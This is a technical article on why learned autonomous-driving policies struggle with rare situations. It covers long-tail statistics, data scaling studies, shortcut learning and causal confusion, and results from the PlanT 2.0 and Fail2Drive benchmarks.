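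If the developers leave all the fixes until the end, they log about 1,000 surprises in either version, so they can't tell from the average rate which version they are in. They can tell from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of surprises that are one-offs to estimate how many future surprises will be of new kinds. With 100 kinds, practically every kind has occurred several times and there are no one-offs. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are one-offs, so about 99 per cent of future surprises will be of kinds that nobody has seen.

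The second version of Koopman's example is extreme because all 100,000 kinds of surprise are equally rare. Under a power law, the most common surprises turn up early, and fixing them brings quick gains before progress slows. The example also treats each surprise as a separate defect, but one repair could cover many related scenes. Koopman thought it would help to generalise from observed cases to classes of unusual situation.

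However, the example assumes that every fix works and does no harm. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault. They also warn that many cars may encounter the same unfamiliar situation before engineers can fix the defect, such as when pedestrians wear costumes across a city on Halloween.

Even after a rare kind of situation has appeared once in the training data, the policy has to learn it from that single example. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman explained that a learner cannot tell whether a lone example is a fluke that will never recur or a sample of a kind with a frequency of around $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. In long-tailed data, enough lone examples belong to real kinds that ignoring them all noticeably reduces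 accuracy. A learner may therefore have to memorise individual examples to reach the best achievable accuracy.

Under the power law, a kind of situation that has occurred once in $n$ recordings will occur on average $1-1/\beta$ times in the next $n$, or 0.2 times at $\beta=1.25$. Ten thousand such kinds would therefore produce about 2,000 further encounters in those recordings. Feldman's argument, however, concerns average accuracy in classification. A driving policy that has memorised one scene with a school bus may still fail when the next bus is at a different angle.

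### The curse of rarity

Whether training can make use of a few examples is a separate question. At each step, the optimiser takes a batch of $b$ examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the effect that a small change in the weight would have on the error for that example. The optimiser moves the weights according to the average,

$$\tilde\mu=\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}Y_i ,$$

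where $Y_i$ is the gradient from example $i$. This average is a noisy estimate of $\mu$, the gradient over the whole training distribution.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) analyses the estimate $\tilde\mu$ when only a small share $\rho$ of the examples is safety-critical. The paper compares it with an estimate $\hat\mu$ that replaces the gradient of every ordinary example with zero. It assumes that the ordinary gradients average to zero, so a single ordinary example may still change the weights, but these changes cancel over many examples. Both estimates then have the expected value $\mu$, and the ordinary examples add only noise to $\tilde\mu$.

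Their theorem compares the variances of the two estimates. It requires a further assumption, that a squared gradient is as large on average for rare examples as for all examples together. Then, for each weight $k$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde\mu_k)\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_k).$$

Under the two assumptions, $b\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_k)=\rho\,E(Y_k^2)-\mu_k^2$. Since $\rho$ is at most 1, this is at most $\rho\,[E(Y_k^2)-\mu_k^2]$, which equals $\rho\,b\operatorname{Var}(\tilde\mu_k)$. If one example in a million is safety-critical, the estimate from all the data, $\tilde\mu_k$, therefore has at least a million times the variance of the estimate from the rare examples, $\hat\mu_k$.

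Liu and Feng describe this as variance growing exponentially with rarity. They define rarity as $-\log_{10}\rho$, so this means growth only in proportion to $1/\rho$. The variance itself probably doesn't grow at all. Under the theorem's second assumption, the variance of the estimate from all examples stays about the same as the critical cases get rarer, and its ratio to the variance of the rare-only estimate rises because the rare-only variance shrinks. Liu and Feng remark that rarity should hardly affect the rare-only variance, which doesn't fit that assumption.

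What does shrink is the signal. If rare examples have an average gradient $m$, then $\mu=\rho m$, which falls in proportion to $\rho$. Averaging over $N$ examples leaves noise of about $s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the typical size of a single gradient. The signal stands out only when $\rho m$ is larger than that, which requires

$$N\gtrsim\frac{(s/m)^2}{\rho^2}.$$

When $\rho$ is one in a million and $m$ is about equal to $s$, the case appears about once in a million examples, but the data have to include a trillion before its effect on the weights exceeds the noise from ordinary driving. Liu and Feng make the point about the signal explicitly in a 2022 preprint with the same title, and it describes the problem better than the variance bound does.

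Liu and Feng treat both assumptions as simplifications, and the two fit different stages of training. They defend the assumption about squared gradients by noting that a network starts with random weights, so its early gradients have little to do with whether an example is rare. But at that stage the policy still has a lot to learn from ordinary examples, and their gradients do not cancel. Later those gradients mostly cancel, but by then the policy is wrong mainly on the rare examples, which should produce larger gradients. If the rare examples' squared gradients were 100 times the average, the variance ratio would drop from a million to 10,000, which is still bad.

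"Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles" argues that the difficulty doesn't depend on a long tail of different rare situations, because even a single kind of rare, dangerous event would be just as hard to learn. Standard methods for rebalancing data usually cope with ratios of less than 1,000 to 1 between common and rare classes, while the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. The imbalance grows as driving improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

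### The fallen motorcyclist

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcycle rider who has fallen and lies in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Suppose a policy plans a path that is off by 10 metres every time it encounters this scene. Ordinary training weights the scene only by its frequency, so if it makes up one in 100 million examples, the error adds a ten-millionth of a metre to the average. Following the logged path one millimetre more closely in all other scenes would reduce the average error 10,000 times as much as correcting this one.

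The companion post *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) calculates how long training takes to pick up a rare case. The calculation uses a small network with one hidden layer that sorts inputs into two classes. Nine in ten inputs are variants of one common scene in which both answers are correct, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, and a coin toss decides which answer is recorded. The rest are rare scenes whose frequencies follow a power law, and each has one fixed answer.

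Training takes $T$ steps, with one example per step. A rare scene with probability $p$ appears about $pT$ times and always pushes the relevant weights in the same direction, so its signal grows as $pT$. The common scene pushes in random directions, because its recorded answer keeps changing. In a space of $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt d$ of each random push falls along the direction that matters for the rare scene. Random pushes add up like the steps of a random walk, which gets about $\sqrt T$ steps from its start, so the noise is about $\sqrt{T/d}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

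$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network learns the scene only once this ratio reaches a constant, which takes $T\gtrsim 1/(dp^2)$ steps. The calculation from Liu and Feng's assumptions gives the same dependence on $1/p^2$. If $p$ is one in a million and $d$ is 1,000, training needs about a billion examples, and by then the rare scene has appeared about 1,000 times.

To get from one scene to the whole tail, let $\epsilon$ be the total probability of all scenes at least as rare as number $i$. For a power law, $\epsilon$ is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$ and $p_i$ to $i^{-\beta}$, so $p_i$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Putting this into the condition on $T$ gives

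$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,\epsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \epsilon\propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)} .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of driving that the network has not yet learned. Its exponent is exactly half that of the missing mass, so the amount of data needed for a given improvement is squared:

| $\beta$ | Data for a tenfold cut in the share never seen | Data for a tenfold cut in the share not yet learned |
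|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 3 | 32 times | 1,000 times |

The last column is not a reliable guide to real cars. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua used a toy network, and they conjecture that the effect is worse in deep networks but do not test this. They also work for Mobileye, which sells driving systems, and the motorcyclist post promotes the company's remedy, scenario boosting, as an alternative to scaling up end-to-end training.

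The toy model also supports the paper's conclusion less than the paper suggests. The paper describes the limits as information-theoretic, but every rare scene in the model has a fixed answer, so a lookup table would get the scene right after a single sighting. The obstacle is the training method, not a lack of information in the data. The value of $d$ also matters, because for any scene with $p$ above $1/d$, the bound requires fewer examples than it takes to encounter the scene once, so noise doesn't increase the number needed. How rare a scene must be before noise becomes a problem in a large driving network is an empirical question. It is still plausible that in driving, too, ambiguous ordinary examples keep disturbing weights that a rare case needs.

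### Are the exponents really below 0.1?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer one piece of empirical support, the "Chinchilla law" for language models, in which they say error falls as $T^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 0.1. Their formula gives an exponent of exactly 0.1 at $\beta=1.25$. With an exponent of 0.1, they calculate that cutting the loss from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ would take about $10^{40}$ times more data and parameters.

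Chinchilla is a language model from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted the final loss of more than 400 training runs with the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta'}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens (word fragments), and $E$ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. The prime distinguishes their data exponent from the $\beta$ of the power law above. Their fitted exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a published chart and repeated the fit. They got 0.35 and 0.37, and traced part of the difference to an optimiser that had stopped too early in the original work. Neither fit is anywhere near 0.1.

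*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), an older study, did report exponents below 0.1, about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. (The figures of 0.73 and 0.27 that Hoffmann and colleagues quote from it describe how to divide a growing computing budget between parameters and data.) Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss with a power law that has no floor, which alone can make an exponent look small. In the refitted formula, going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens cuts the data term from 0.197 to 0.085, a factor of 2.3. But with the floor of 1.817 included and unlimited parameters, the total loss falls only from 2.015 to 1.902. Fitting a power law without a floor to those two totals would give an exponent of 0.025.

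So the results from the toy network and the Chinchilla study do not agree. With the published and refitted data exponents, the $10^{40}$ figure drops to between $10^{11}$ and $10^{14}$, and it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. These are still impossible amounts of data. But a language model's average loss is poor evidence that rare driving failures will decline either quickly or slowly, since an average can fall at a reasonable rate while some class of scenarios does not improve at all.

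### What the driving studies measured

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how average error depends on hours of data. The researchers, at Nvidia, trained a camera-based policy on each of ten datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours. Each dataset contained the previous one and was twice its size. The recordings came from more than ten countries, with separate areas for training and testing. The policy planned three seconds ahead and was scored on the distance between the end of its planned path and where the recorded car ended up.

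That error fell as a power law with an exponent of about $-0.4$, plus a constant floor. With 8,192 hours of data, it was 0.91 metres. From there, Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent 29,000, and 5 per cent 273,000. These figures may be too low, because when the researchers extrapolated from the smaller datasets, they predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for a score that took 8,192.

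Reducing the error further takes so much data because the fitted curve has a floor, an error level that more data does not lower, and not because its exponent is small. The floor makes up about 93 per cent of the remaining error, so more data can remove at most about 7 per cent. Part of the floor is due to the model, since a larger image network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours of data.

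The study did not score rare situations separately, but it did split the results by manoeuvre. Lane keeping made up 91.8 per cent of the data, turns 5.2 per cent and lane changes 3 per cent. The error for lane changes was larger than for lane keeping, at 1.54 metres against 0.88, and fell more slowly with more data. This fits the idea that less common cases improve later, though lane changes may simply be harder to predict. Lane changes also gained the most from the larger network, which needed 78 per cent less data to match the smaller network's performance on them, compared with 64 per cent less for lane keeping.

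Another of their experiments shows that an average can hide progress on a minority of cases. With 512 hours of data, adding two side cameras improved lane changes and turns by 4 to 5 per cent but had almost no effect on lane keeping or the overall score.

These results are all open-loop. Naumann and colleagues also put their policies in control of a simulated car on two quiet highway routes. The average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area stopped increasing at around one kilometre, once the policies had been trained on 256 hours of data. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images helped. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to the car's own errors, which put it in unfamiliar positions.

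Waymo's own study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), found a better result in closed-loop tests, where the number of failed scenarios fell as computing power increased, following a power law plus a constant. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models took in lists of road users, lanes and traffic lights instead of camera images, and predicted how all the road users would move. After a short extra round of training to follow a route, each model drove in 30-second simulations with other road users that could react to it.

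Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons found no such link between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models with different designs. That can't explain the Nvidia plateau, where the design stayed the same and only the data grew. Waymo's models did not use camera images, which may matter more, because the simulator did not have to produce realistic pictures and the models did not have to interpret them. The Waymo team also varied model size and data together, and cautions that its range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a law for closed-loop driving.

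The Waymo result is encouraging but indirect evidence about rare cases. Baniodeh and colleagues chose closed-loop scenarios that were interesting and diverse, so the test was harder than average driving. But they counted a scenario as failed if the car collided or travelled significantly further or less far than the human driver had. A model could therefore fail fewer scenarios by hesitating less at junctions, without avoiding any more collisions. They give no separate figures for collisions or for any scenario class.

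In one study, researchers report that uninteresting behaviour such as driving straight dominates the training data. For a given computing budget, their best models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed more data. They suspect this is partly because it takes a lot of data to capture less common kinds of driving. They leave open whether a model could learn from less data if harder scenarios were sampled more often.

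### Adding examples of one rare type

For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto to collect 4 million driving demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, and sorted them into 23 scenario types. They trained policies on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations. The average distance from the recorded path fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of $-0.188$, so ten times the data cut the error by about 35 per cent.

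In closed-loop tests, the pattern did not hold for every measure. Zheng and colleagues tested the policies in 100 digitally reconstructed scenes and scored five aspects of the driving. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly. The researchers suggest that small improvements in matching the recorded path eventually stop making much difference to safety, and that the mix of data then matters more than the amount. One hundred scenes is a small test, and they acknowledge that its conditions did not fully match those of the open-loop tests.

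To test the mix, they picked two scenario types on which the policy did poorly and gave it more examples of them, while keeping the total at 2 million. One type, a merge from a side road onto a main road, had only 643 examples, or 0.03 per cent of the data. Raising this to 1,485 cut the open-loop error on such merges by 16.9 per cent, and raising it to 2,569 cut it by 22.8 per cent. The other type, a lane change towards a side road, went from 4,972 examples to 7,218 and then 21,836, with cuts of 9.7 and 32.9 per cent. (Zheng and colleagues call the first step a doubling for both types, but their own counts show increases of 131 and 45 per cent.)

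By the overall power law, cutting the average error by 22.8 per cent would take a dataset about four times as large, or 6 million extra demonstrations. Fewer than 2,000 extra merge demonstrations were enough to cut the merge error by the same proportion. Quadrupling the merges helped merges about as much as quadrupling everything helps the average, but without the millions of ordinary demonstrations. Engineers can do this only for a type of situation they have already identified, though, and a side-road merge with hundreds of examples is very different from a fallen motorcyclist with none.

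Zheng and colleagues also tested the policy on two scenario types they had removed from training: steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and turning combined with waiting in a queue. After training on 50,000 demonstrations of the remaining 21 types, the policy did clearly worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap had mostly closed, and the policy's error on the highway obstacles was lower than in the comparison scenes.

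Their explanation is that the policy had learned high-speed driving from some examples and steering round obstacles at low speed from others, and could combine the two. More ordinary data can therefore help with a kind of situation that is absent from the data, an effect that the missing mass does not measure. The evidence comes from two scenario types tested in open loop, and the training data contained many examples of the parts that make up each type. Combining skills in this way works only if the policy has learned to respond to the obstacle itself rather than to a cue that usually accompanies it.

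## What learned policies do when a familiar case is changed

Suppose engineers record a thousand encounters with roadworks, varying the weather, the street and the traffic, but a row of cones marks the blocked lane in every recording. A policy trained on these recordings could learn to steer around anything that blocks its lane, or it could learn to change lanes whenever cones appear. Both rules fit all the recordings and would fit more of the same kind, so neither training nor testing on such recordings can distinguish them. The variations teach the policy to disregard only the features that were varied, so it can still learn to rely on anything that stayed constant, such as the cones.

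A small calculation shows which rule training tends to favour. Let $x_1$ be 1 when something blocks the lane and 0 when the lane is free. The cones produce a second signal, $x_2=kx_1$, which always appears together with the first and is $k$ times as strong. The policy's steering response is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the right response to a blocked lane is 1. Every pair of weights with $w_1+kw_2=1$ then has zero training error. An optimiser that starts from zero raises each weight in proportion to the strength of its input, and it stops at

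$$w_1=\frac{1}{1+k^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{k}{1+k^2}.$$

With $k=3$, the cones account for 90 per cent of the response, so a blocked lane without cones produces only a tenth of the correct swerve. Adding more recordings with cones changes nothing, because the error on them is already zero. Recordings without cones would shift the weight onto $x_1$, but if they make up a small share $q$ of the data, the correction takes a number of steps proportional to $1/q$. Real networks are nonlinear and have far more than two inputs, but they share the basic problem that many different rules fit the data and the optimiser reaches one that is easy to find.

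### Stars, moons and cows

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the idea to connect failures in image recognition, language processing and other fields. Its simplest demonstration is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when location no longer indicated the category, its accuracy fell to chance. The network could also have separated the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

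In real photographs, the association comes from the world itself. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. They also describe a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than others.

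Geirhos and colleagues argue that a larger dataset rarely removes such a cue, because it reproduces the same association. A thousand times as many cow photographs would still mostly show cows on grass. Engineers can deliberately break an association, but only if they know about the shortcut. Doing so has worked against some shortcuts, such as image networks' reliance on texture over shape.

### A brake light on the dashboard

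A policy can also learn to act on a consequence of the right action, or on something that merely accompanies it. This error is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of a camera image that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so a policy can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a car that relies on it does not brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered in the training images, the policy would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

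The dashboard example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues support it with results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of two policies received the car's recent path as an extra input. That policy predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99 for the other. But when the two policies drove, its distance score was 46 per cent lower and it had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

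The recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers rarely change their actions from one moment to the next. A policy can therefore score well by repeating the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem" and treats it as a common form of causal confusion. Such a policy is wrong mainly at the few moments when a driver starts to brake or turn, so its errors barely affect an average over all recorded frames. An open-loop test won't reveal the problem, because the recorded history comes from a driver who did brake in time.

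De Haan and colleagues propose addressing this problem with interventions that test what causes an expert's actions. If someone switched the dashboard light on by hand, an expert driver would not brake, so the light is not the cause of braking. Such experiments need an expert to consult or a safe place to let candidate policies drive. The problem persists, and *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked to guide the network towards the relevant parts of the image.

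Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car that is standing still in the training data nearly always stays still in the next frame, so low speed predicts no throttle. Some of their policies stopped, for example at a red light, and then failed to start again, which the researchers called the inertia problem. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of test drives that failed this way rose with the amount of data. Most of the best overall results came from only 10 hours. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

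All of that driving came from one small simulated town, so the extra 90 hours added more repetition than variety. The result doesn't conflict with the scaling studies, because average error fell there as varied real driving was added. It does show that a larger dataset can make a policy rely more on the wrong cue.

### Equal on the test, different on new data

The calculation with the cones had many solutions with zero error. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the implications for large networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on new data.

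Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary images, but on 51 per cent of a set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings and positions.

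D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model must use a bad cue to get the best possible score on the training distribution. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. The marks contained real information about the doctors' judgement, so any model that made full use of the data would have used them, and retraining would have produced the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the right cue can score just as well, and whether training finds it depends partly on chance. The two ideas overlap, because different seeds can also lead to different shortcuts.

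Codevilla and colleagues had seen something similar in driving a year earlier. They trained two policies with the same data and settings but different seeds. One tended to run into other cars, while the other had fewer crashes but often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. So a company that retrains its policy and gets the same average score can't assume the new version fails in the same rare situations as the old one.

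### A planner that receives the true positions

When a camera-based policy hits an obstacle, it is hard to tell whether the network failed to detect the object or detected it and planned badly. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) removed that ambiguity by using a planner without cameras. It receives the true position, size, orientation and speed of nearby road users and obstacles from the CARLA simulator, plus a simple map and the route. It was trained on about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a hand-written program with full access to the simulator's data. The planner achieved the highest driving score of any learned planner on Bench2Drive, a widely used set of short CARLA routes.

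The researchers then edited the object list and looked at the planned path. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, or to the right of the car's path, the planner still swerved as if the site were straight ahead. When they left the site in the lane but removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the large warning sign. Apart from parked vehicles, the only stationary obstacles on the object list in training had come from construction sites, so the planner did not have to learn that objects in general take up space.

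Another test placed the car behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic, where it should wait. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car a little at a time and left everything else unchanged. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, despite the oncoming traffic. PDM-Lite steers out to overtake only when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car always meant a clear road. This is the same kind of causal confusion as in the dashboard example, because the rotation results from the decision to go. The training data included artificially shifted and rotated positions, which weakened the effect but did not remove it.

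The planner had also memorised the shape of PDM-Lite's lane changes. When it was placed closer to an obstacle than usual, it did not plan a sharper turn, and its path ran through the obstacle. In a scenario where a parked car pulls out, the planner slowed down before the car moved, because that arrangement of parked cars occurs only in that scenario. The early braking delayed the simulator's trigger for the car to pull out. As a result, the planner ended up closer to the parked car than it had ever been in training. It then planned to drive on at 36 km/h and caused a collision.

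Gerstenecker and colleagues expect most of these habits to appear in camera-based models trained on the same data, because the habits come from the data and from PDM-Lite's rigid driving. They are less sure that the findings apply outside CARLA.

### One hundred pairs of routes

The *PlanT 2.0* tests mostly examined planned paths in edited scenes. In April 2026, the same three researchers published *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a closed-loop test for learned policies of all kinds. It has 100 pairs of CARLA routes, which average about 220 metres in length. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one is a standard CARLA situation and the other makes a single change to it, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes, and the rules forbid training on any of them. A policy that fails on both routes may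 drive poorly in general, while one that fails only on the changed route has trouble with the change.

Seven learned models drove every route with three random seeds. The success rate is the percentage of routes that a model solved correctly:

| Model | Input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
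| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, vision-language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | Full simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms, with the average going from 63 to 48 per cent of routes. Neither better sensors nor broader pretraining protected a model from this drop. SimLingo, which builds on a network already trained on images and text outside driving, had a larger drop than any other model that used sensors.

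For individual scenarios, Gerstenecker and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the success rate $S$ and the driving score $D$, which is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for collisions and other infractions:

$$H=\frac{2DS}{D+S}.$$

If a model never succeeds, $S$ is zero and so is $H$, no matter how far the car drove. A fall from 100 to 0 therefore means the model went from solving every run to solving none. The detailed analysis covers only HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four models that drove reliably on the standard routes. Relative changes mean little when a model starts with a very low score. For example, UniAD's score on obstacle avoidance rose by 84 per cent on the changed routes, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

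### Cones, signs and hay bales

The clearest results come from construction sites with parts missing. PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the warning sign, which confirms the earlier finding with the planner in control of the car. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead. Its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed, although it had handled construction sites poorly even with the sign. SimLingo's score fell only from 76 to 56. Every model faced the same blocked lane, but at least two had learned to avoid it using different cues.

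None of the four models coped with unfamiliar objects in the lane. Their scores ranged from 11 for HiP-AD to 23 for TransFuser++, even though the obstacles were large and easy to see. TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, but these measurements help only if the policy has learned to act on them. In one example, the obstacle stands out in the lidar data, but the network detected no object there and the car did not avoid it.

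Detection does not guarantee a sensible plan either. In another type of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. PlanT, which had the true positions of the objects, lost 69.5 per cent of its score in these scenes.

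On five routes, a wall stood across the road. Four of the walls had a life-size picture of a road on them, and the fifth was plain brick. All four models scored about 100 on the matching routes without walls and 0 on the routes with them. SimLingo planned to continue along the road in one picture and identified a vehicle in it. The models also failed at the brick wall, so the misleading pictures cannot be the whole explanation.

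When a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it had collisions in 87 per cent of runs. Its accompanying text often described a car or cyclist that was not there. The training data had examples of following vehicles but not of following pedestrians.

Gerstenecker and colleagues classify the blocked roads, walls and walking pedestrians as tests of new behaviour, together with pedestrians who cross at a construction site. In this category, the four models' scores fell by 53.6 per cent on average, against 33.6 per cent for steering around altered obstacles. For walls, blocked roads and pedestrians in the lane, however, the matching route is an empty road, so the pair compares ordinary lane keeping with a task that the model had never seen. This is a fair test of an unfamiliar situation, but not of a small change to a familiar one.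 The construction sites are better evidence of how the models handle small changes, but the samples are small. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, or about six per class, and a single variant such as "no cones" may rest on one or two pairs.

### Where the models coped

The four models did much better when the right response was to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, and their average score fell by only 7.2 per cent. They often yielded to animals where training had shown only pedestrians, particularly to upright, long-legged ones such as deer and zebras. They had more trouble with pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD's detector tended to place its "pedestrian" box around an animal's legs, so part of the success may have depended on the animals' resemblance to people.

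Snow, stickers and other obstructions on stop signs had no effect on three of the four models. One of these, PlanT, gets the stopping line from the simulator rather than by detecting the sign, so it could hardly have been affected. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of runs, but it still recognised the signs and lost points for stopping too far from the line. The models had more trouble when an ordinary car, instead of an emergency vehicle, took priority at a junction. SimLingo and PlanT then had more collisions, apparently because only emergency vehicles had broken the right-of-way rule in training.

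Slowing down may transfer better than steering because CARLA offers more varied examples of it. Drivers there must brake for cars, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights, but swerve around only a few kinds of obstacle. This explanation would fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that a policy trained on enough real demonstrations could combine skills from different situations. Better transfer of braking also helps safety, since braking is often the best response to something unfamiliar.

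Most of the models also ignored things that did not matter, such as crowds on the pavement or a picture of a child on a bus stop. The four models' scores in this category fell by an average of 4.4 per cent. The exceptions were SimLingo, which slowed down more than necessary, and, more seriously, PlanT, which swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line, about where a cone would stand at a construction site.

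However, a policy that ignores everything unfamiliar would also score well in this category. TransFuser++ scored 94 out of 100 when the right response was to drive on, but 23 when unfamiliar objects blocked its lane. Part of the higher score may come from the same tendency to ignore unfamiliar objects that led it to hit the dangerous ones.

### The rule-based expert

The hand-written program PDMLite-F2D lost only 1.8 per cent of its success rate, but it had perfect information about the simulated world, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenario classes. They included it to show that a car can complete nearly all of the routes. Its small drop therefore does not show that rules generalise and learned policies do not. PlanT also had true positions, but not the extra rules, and it had the largest drop.

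A follow-up study, *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026), tested the extended program on an obstacle it had not been prepared for, a vending machine partly in the lane. The machine stuck out by different amounts, always leaving enough room to pass, but the program hit it in every run. Hand-written rules can have gaps too, though engineers can look for those gaps by reading the rules.

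Bulat and colleagues also object to the driving score. They parked two cars on either side of a road and narrowed the gap between them in steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. In one comparison with the gap fully closed, the model TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive forced its way past and scored 54.5. BridgeDrive scored higher because the penalty for contact was smaller than the reward for finishing more of the route. This problem affects Fail2Drive less, because its blocked roads clear after a minute and it counts the success rate separately.

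Their method also shows how much a failure can depend on the particular obstacle. TransFuser++ did not stop reliably for Fail2Drive's trucks, vans and hay bales, but it stopped in all 12 runs in which the parked cars left too little room. SimLingo hit the cars in all 12. Models that stopped for the parked cars still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic. The claim that a model stops when the road is blocked is therefore incomplete without a description of the obstacle.

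### What has improved since

Newer models score higher on Fail2Drive, but they still lose about the same share of their success when a familiar route is changed. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which BridgeDrive solves 95 per cent of standard routes and 75 per cent of changed ones. The best learned model in the original study solved 61 per cent of the changed routes. BridgeDrive's relative drop of 21.1 per cent is close to the average in that study. TFv6 lost 24.3 per cent, and the smallest loss among the newer models was 17.2 per cent.

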